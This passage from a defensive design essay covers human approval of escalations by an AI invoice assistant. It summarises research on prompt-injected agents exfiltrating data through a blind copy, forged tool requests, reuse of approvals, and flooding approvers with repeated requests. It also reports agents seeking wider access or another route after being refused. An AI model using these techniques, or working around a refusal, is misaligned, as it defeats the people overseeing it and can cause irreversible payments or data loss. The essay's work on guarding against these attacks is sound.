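Ordinary code should write this card, because an agent's description can leave out the part that matters. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to the attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's own description of it, and all 15 refused when they saw a card that trusted code had produced from the actual email. Across 23 attacks, the models' refusal rate was 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the card.

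With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests. In most of these cases they objected to placeholder text in the test material, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the results show how much information the card provides but not how carefully a clerk would read it.

The 15 models did equally well whether or not the card included the agent's explanation, marked as untrusted. But against a simulated approver who believes the agent's words whenever they appear, attacks with forged explanations succeeded 54% of the time when the card included the explanation and 5% when it did not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar choice for the automatic reviewer in the company's coding agent, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools.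 In Anthropic's tests, including the prose and tool output made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

An escalation card loses very little by leaving explanations out, since the failed answers are already choices from a list.

### Forged requests and forged approvals

An attacker can also forge parts of the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's software library passed on whatever the server wrote, including 400 blank characters that could push text off the screen. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so the finding is a reason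 to avoid using the ordinary mode for approvals.

A supplier could try the same thing with an invoice's file name, for example by ending it with "verified supplier". The card should therefore identify the invoice by the company's own number. If the clerk needs to see a name the supplier chose, the software should put it in quotation marks, limit its length and make unusual characters visible.

The approval must also come through a channel that neither the supplier nor the controller can write to. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents under attack, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it, even though they did not own the agent. If the invoice assistant accepted approvals by email reply, a supplier could approve an escalation in the same way, so clerks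 should approve escalations on a separate page.

### Why an approval must name one exact request

Two of Dongol's example agents show how an attacker can use an approval given in good faith. In both, Alice's agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

In *Tool Approval*, Alice's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. The attacker's email includes an instruction to send her private data. If the model follows that instruction after Alice approves her reply but before the plan sends the reply, the private data goes out under her approval. The guard then blocks her reply because the approval has already been used.

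In *Call Approval*, a person approves the exact reply, and the guard allows only a message identical to it. Dongol proves that, for every injection that tries to send messages, the attacker receives only the approved replies, in order, provided that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

The one exception is when the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply. The guard then allows the injected message, and the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the agent's steps learns that the data and the reply are the same.

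### One document, one question, one format, one use

An approval that lets the controller "use free text once" has the same fault as Tool Approval. A clerk might intend it for the window cleaner's blurred scan. If a hostile invoice fails next, the controller could use the approval on that invoice instead, leaving none for the window cleaner's. An attacker could cause this with a well-timed "cannot tell", without injecting the controller.

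The approval should therefore fix everything that could change between the clerk's decision and its use:

```
approval = {
    document: fingerprint of the exact contents of invoice 4417
    question: "What is this invoice for?"
    format:   up to 200 printable characters
    uses:     1
    expires:  in 10 minutes
}
```

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Without it, a supplier who sends a link could replace the invoice after the clerk has looked at it. Fixing the question stops the controller from asking something more open-ended, such as what it should do next. The limit of one use is there because each further answer would carry another 1,314 bits.

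As with the budget, the guard should mark the approval as used before it questions the reader, and it should send its own stored copy of the question. Existing software often lacks these protections. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval features of widely used agent frameworks. The action could change after approval in four of the eight cases where they could measure this. In five cases, restoring an earlier state of the agent let one approval work twice.

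The supplier can also learn something from how long a clerk takes to decide, but sending every receipt at a fixed time of day would hide most of it.

Even with all five fields, the clerk's approval is less exact than that of Alice, who has read the words she approves. The clerk approves 200 characters that the reader has yet to write. A designer can close this gap by having the reader answer first. The software holds the answer as an opaque value, and the clerk reads it and decides whether to release that exact text to the controller. This design is much closer to Call Approval, although Dongol's proof does not cover it. A clerk would probably notice an order to pay someone, but would be less likely to notice a false statement, such as the one that misled the controller in the tests of Twin Agent.

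### A test of one-use approvals

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested approvals of this kind for commands that an agent runs on a computer. Each approval works once and covers the exact bytes of the file that will run. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks. The main measure is how many of 117 disguised dangerous commands the system permits.

| Set-up | Disguised commands permitted |
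|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% |
| The full design, including one-use approvals | 30.8% |
| The full design inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The approvals account for only part of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%. The last step, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer. Checking the exact bytes raised the share of post-approval tampering attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it made no difference to disguised commands, because the disguise is already there when the gate approves them. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reused approvals blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

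The final set-up wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but they needed to write to locations the sandbox protected. An escalation guard could fail in a similar way if a clerk could approve a format that the guard's list forbids.

The study had no human approver and counted every request for approval as granted, so its figures describe a system whose approver agrees to everything. In one unattended run, the agent responded to a refusal by asking for wider access, and the request failed because nobody was there to grant it. The study notes that "humans are persuadable" but does not establish what would happen with a person present.

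### How often do people approve the wrong thing?

The best figures come from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

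In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making that reviewer the default, so independent confirmation would help. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But smaller studies point the same way. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

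People seem to look more closely at some requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. An escalation request will be more like a plan than a routine prompt if it is rare and gives the clerk something to evaluate.

An attacker can also wear an approver down with repeated requests. In the 2022 breach of Uber, an attacker who had a contractor's password kept triggering login requests until the contractor accepted one. The same method can be used through an agent's approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven cases where they could measure it, and in five frameworks one model step could raise 20 requests at once. Adding limits to their own design reduced the success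 rate of flooding against a simulated approver from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

### A budget for approvals

If an approver wrongly accepts each hostile request with probability *p*, independently, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of wrongly approving each request | 1 request | 3 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | almost 100% |
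| 86.4%, as in Anthropic's test | 86% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

Approvals need a budget because even a careful clerk will probably make a mistake if an attacker can ask 20 times (first row). A budget helps little if the approver no longer reads the requests, because they will probably accept the first one (last row). The rate in the last row comes from people who were seeing one prompt after another, so a clerk who gets one request a day may do much better.

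A budget should therefore also help by keeping requests rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that safety was highest when the agent referred only some of its actions for review. A simulation by Kodathala and colleagues gave a similar result. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The last two figures are close, and their order depends on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire.

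For the invoice assistant, the guard could allow escalations to an amount and date without asking, within the ordinary escalation budget, and ask a clerk only about escalations to free text. If 50 honest invoices arrive each day and 2% are unclear, a budget of three requests a day covers every unclear invoice on 98% of days. The guard should count requests rather than approvals against this budget and, once it is used up, put any further invoices on hold without asking the clerk.

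A tired clerk will want an "always allow" button. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a similar option, which let an approver accept later requests of the same kind in advance. It lowered one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with an attentive approver but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because a single click also approved later requests. If the company offers such a button, it should cover only a typed answer from a single supplier. For example, a clerk could always allow the window cleaner's invoices to return a type of work from the company's list.

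### When to ask and when to refuse

Suppose a held invoice takes a clerk three minutes, as before, and an escalation request takes one. For the 21 unclear invoices in every 1,000, asking saves 42 minutes, worth £14 if the clerk costs £20 an hour. One of the 21 is hostile. If a short message misleads the controller 4.7% of the time, the rate Hu and colleagues measured, and the largest possible payment is £10,000, the expected loss is

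*p* × 0.047 × £10,000.

The loss comes to about £24 if the clerk wrongly approves 5% of hostile requests, and about £406 at the rate in Anthropic's test. In both cases, the company does better to put every unclear invoice on hold. With a payment limit of £1,000, the losses fall to about £2 and £41, so asking the clerk would be worthwhile only if the clerk is careful.

Software repair is different because the approver needs more than three minutes to answer the question. Typed answers prevented Jacob and colleagues' agent from making 42 of 180 repairs. Suppose each repair takes a programmer three hours, and judging a request to let the reader send a sentence of explanation takes ten minutes. Asking about all 42 would take seven hours. If the explanations recovered only half of the repairs, they would save 63 hours of programming. A programmer will usually also review the finished change before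 anyone uses it, so the company has a second chance to catch an attack, whereas the payment from a hostile invoice may be impossible to reverse.

Refusal should also be the default when nobody is available. In the separation-of-duties design, a request that gets no answer within a fixed time counts as refused. If the assistant runs overnight, the guard can hold its requests until morning, but it should never approve them without an answer.

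A refusal also has to be final for that invoice. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents look for another way after a denial, and a controller might reword its question until a clerk gives in. Anthropic's software lets its agent try a safer approach after a block, but stops it and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. There is less reason to allow further attempts in the invoice assistant, so after one refusal the guard can treat the invoice as it does when the budget runs out, without asking the clerk again.
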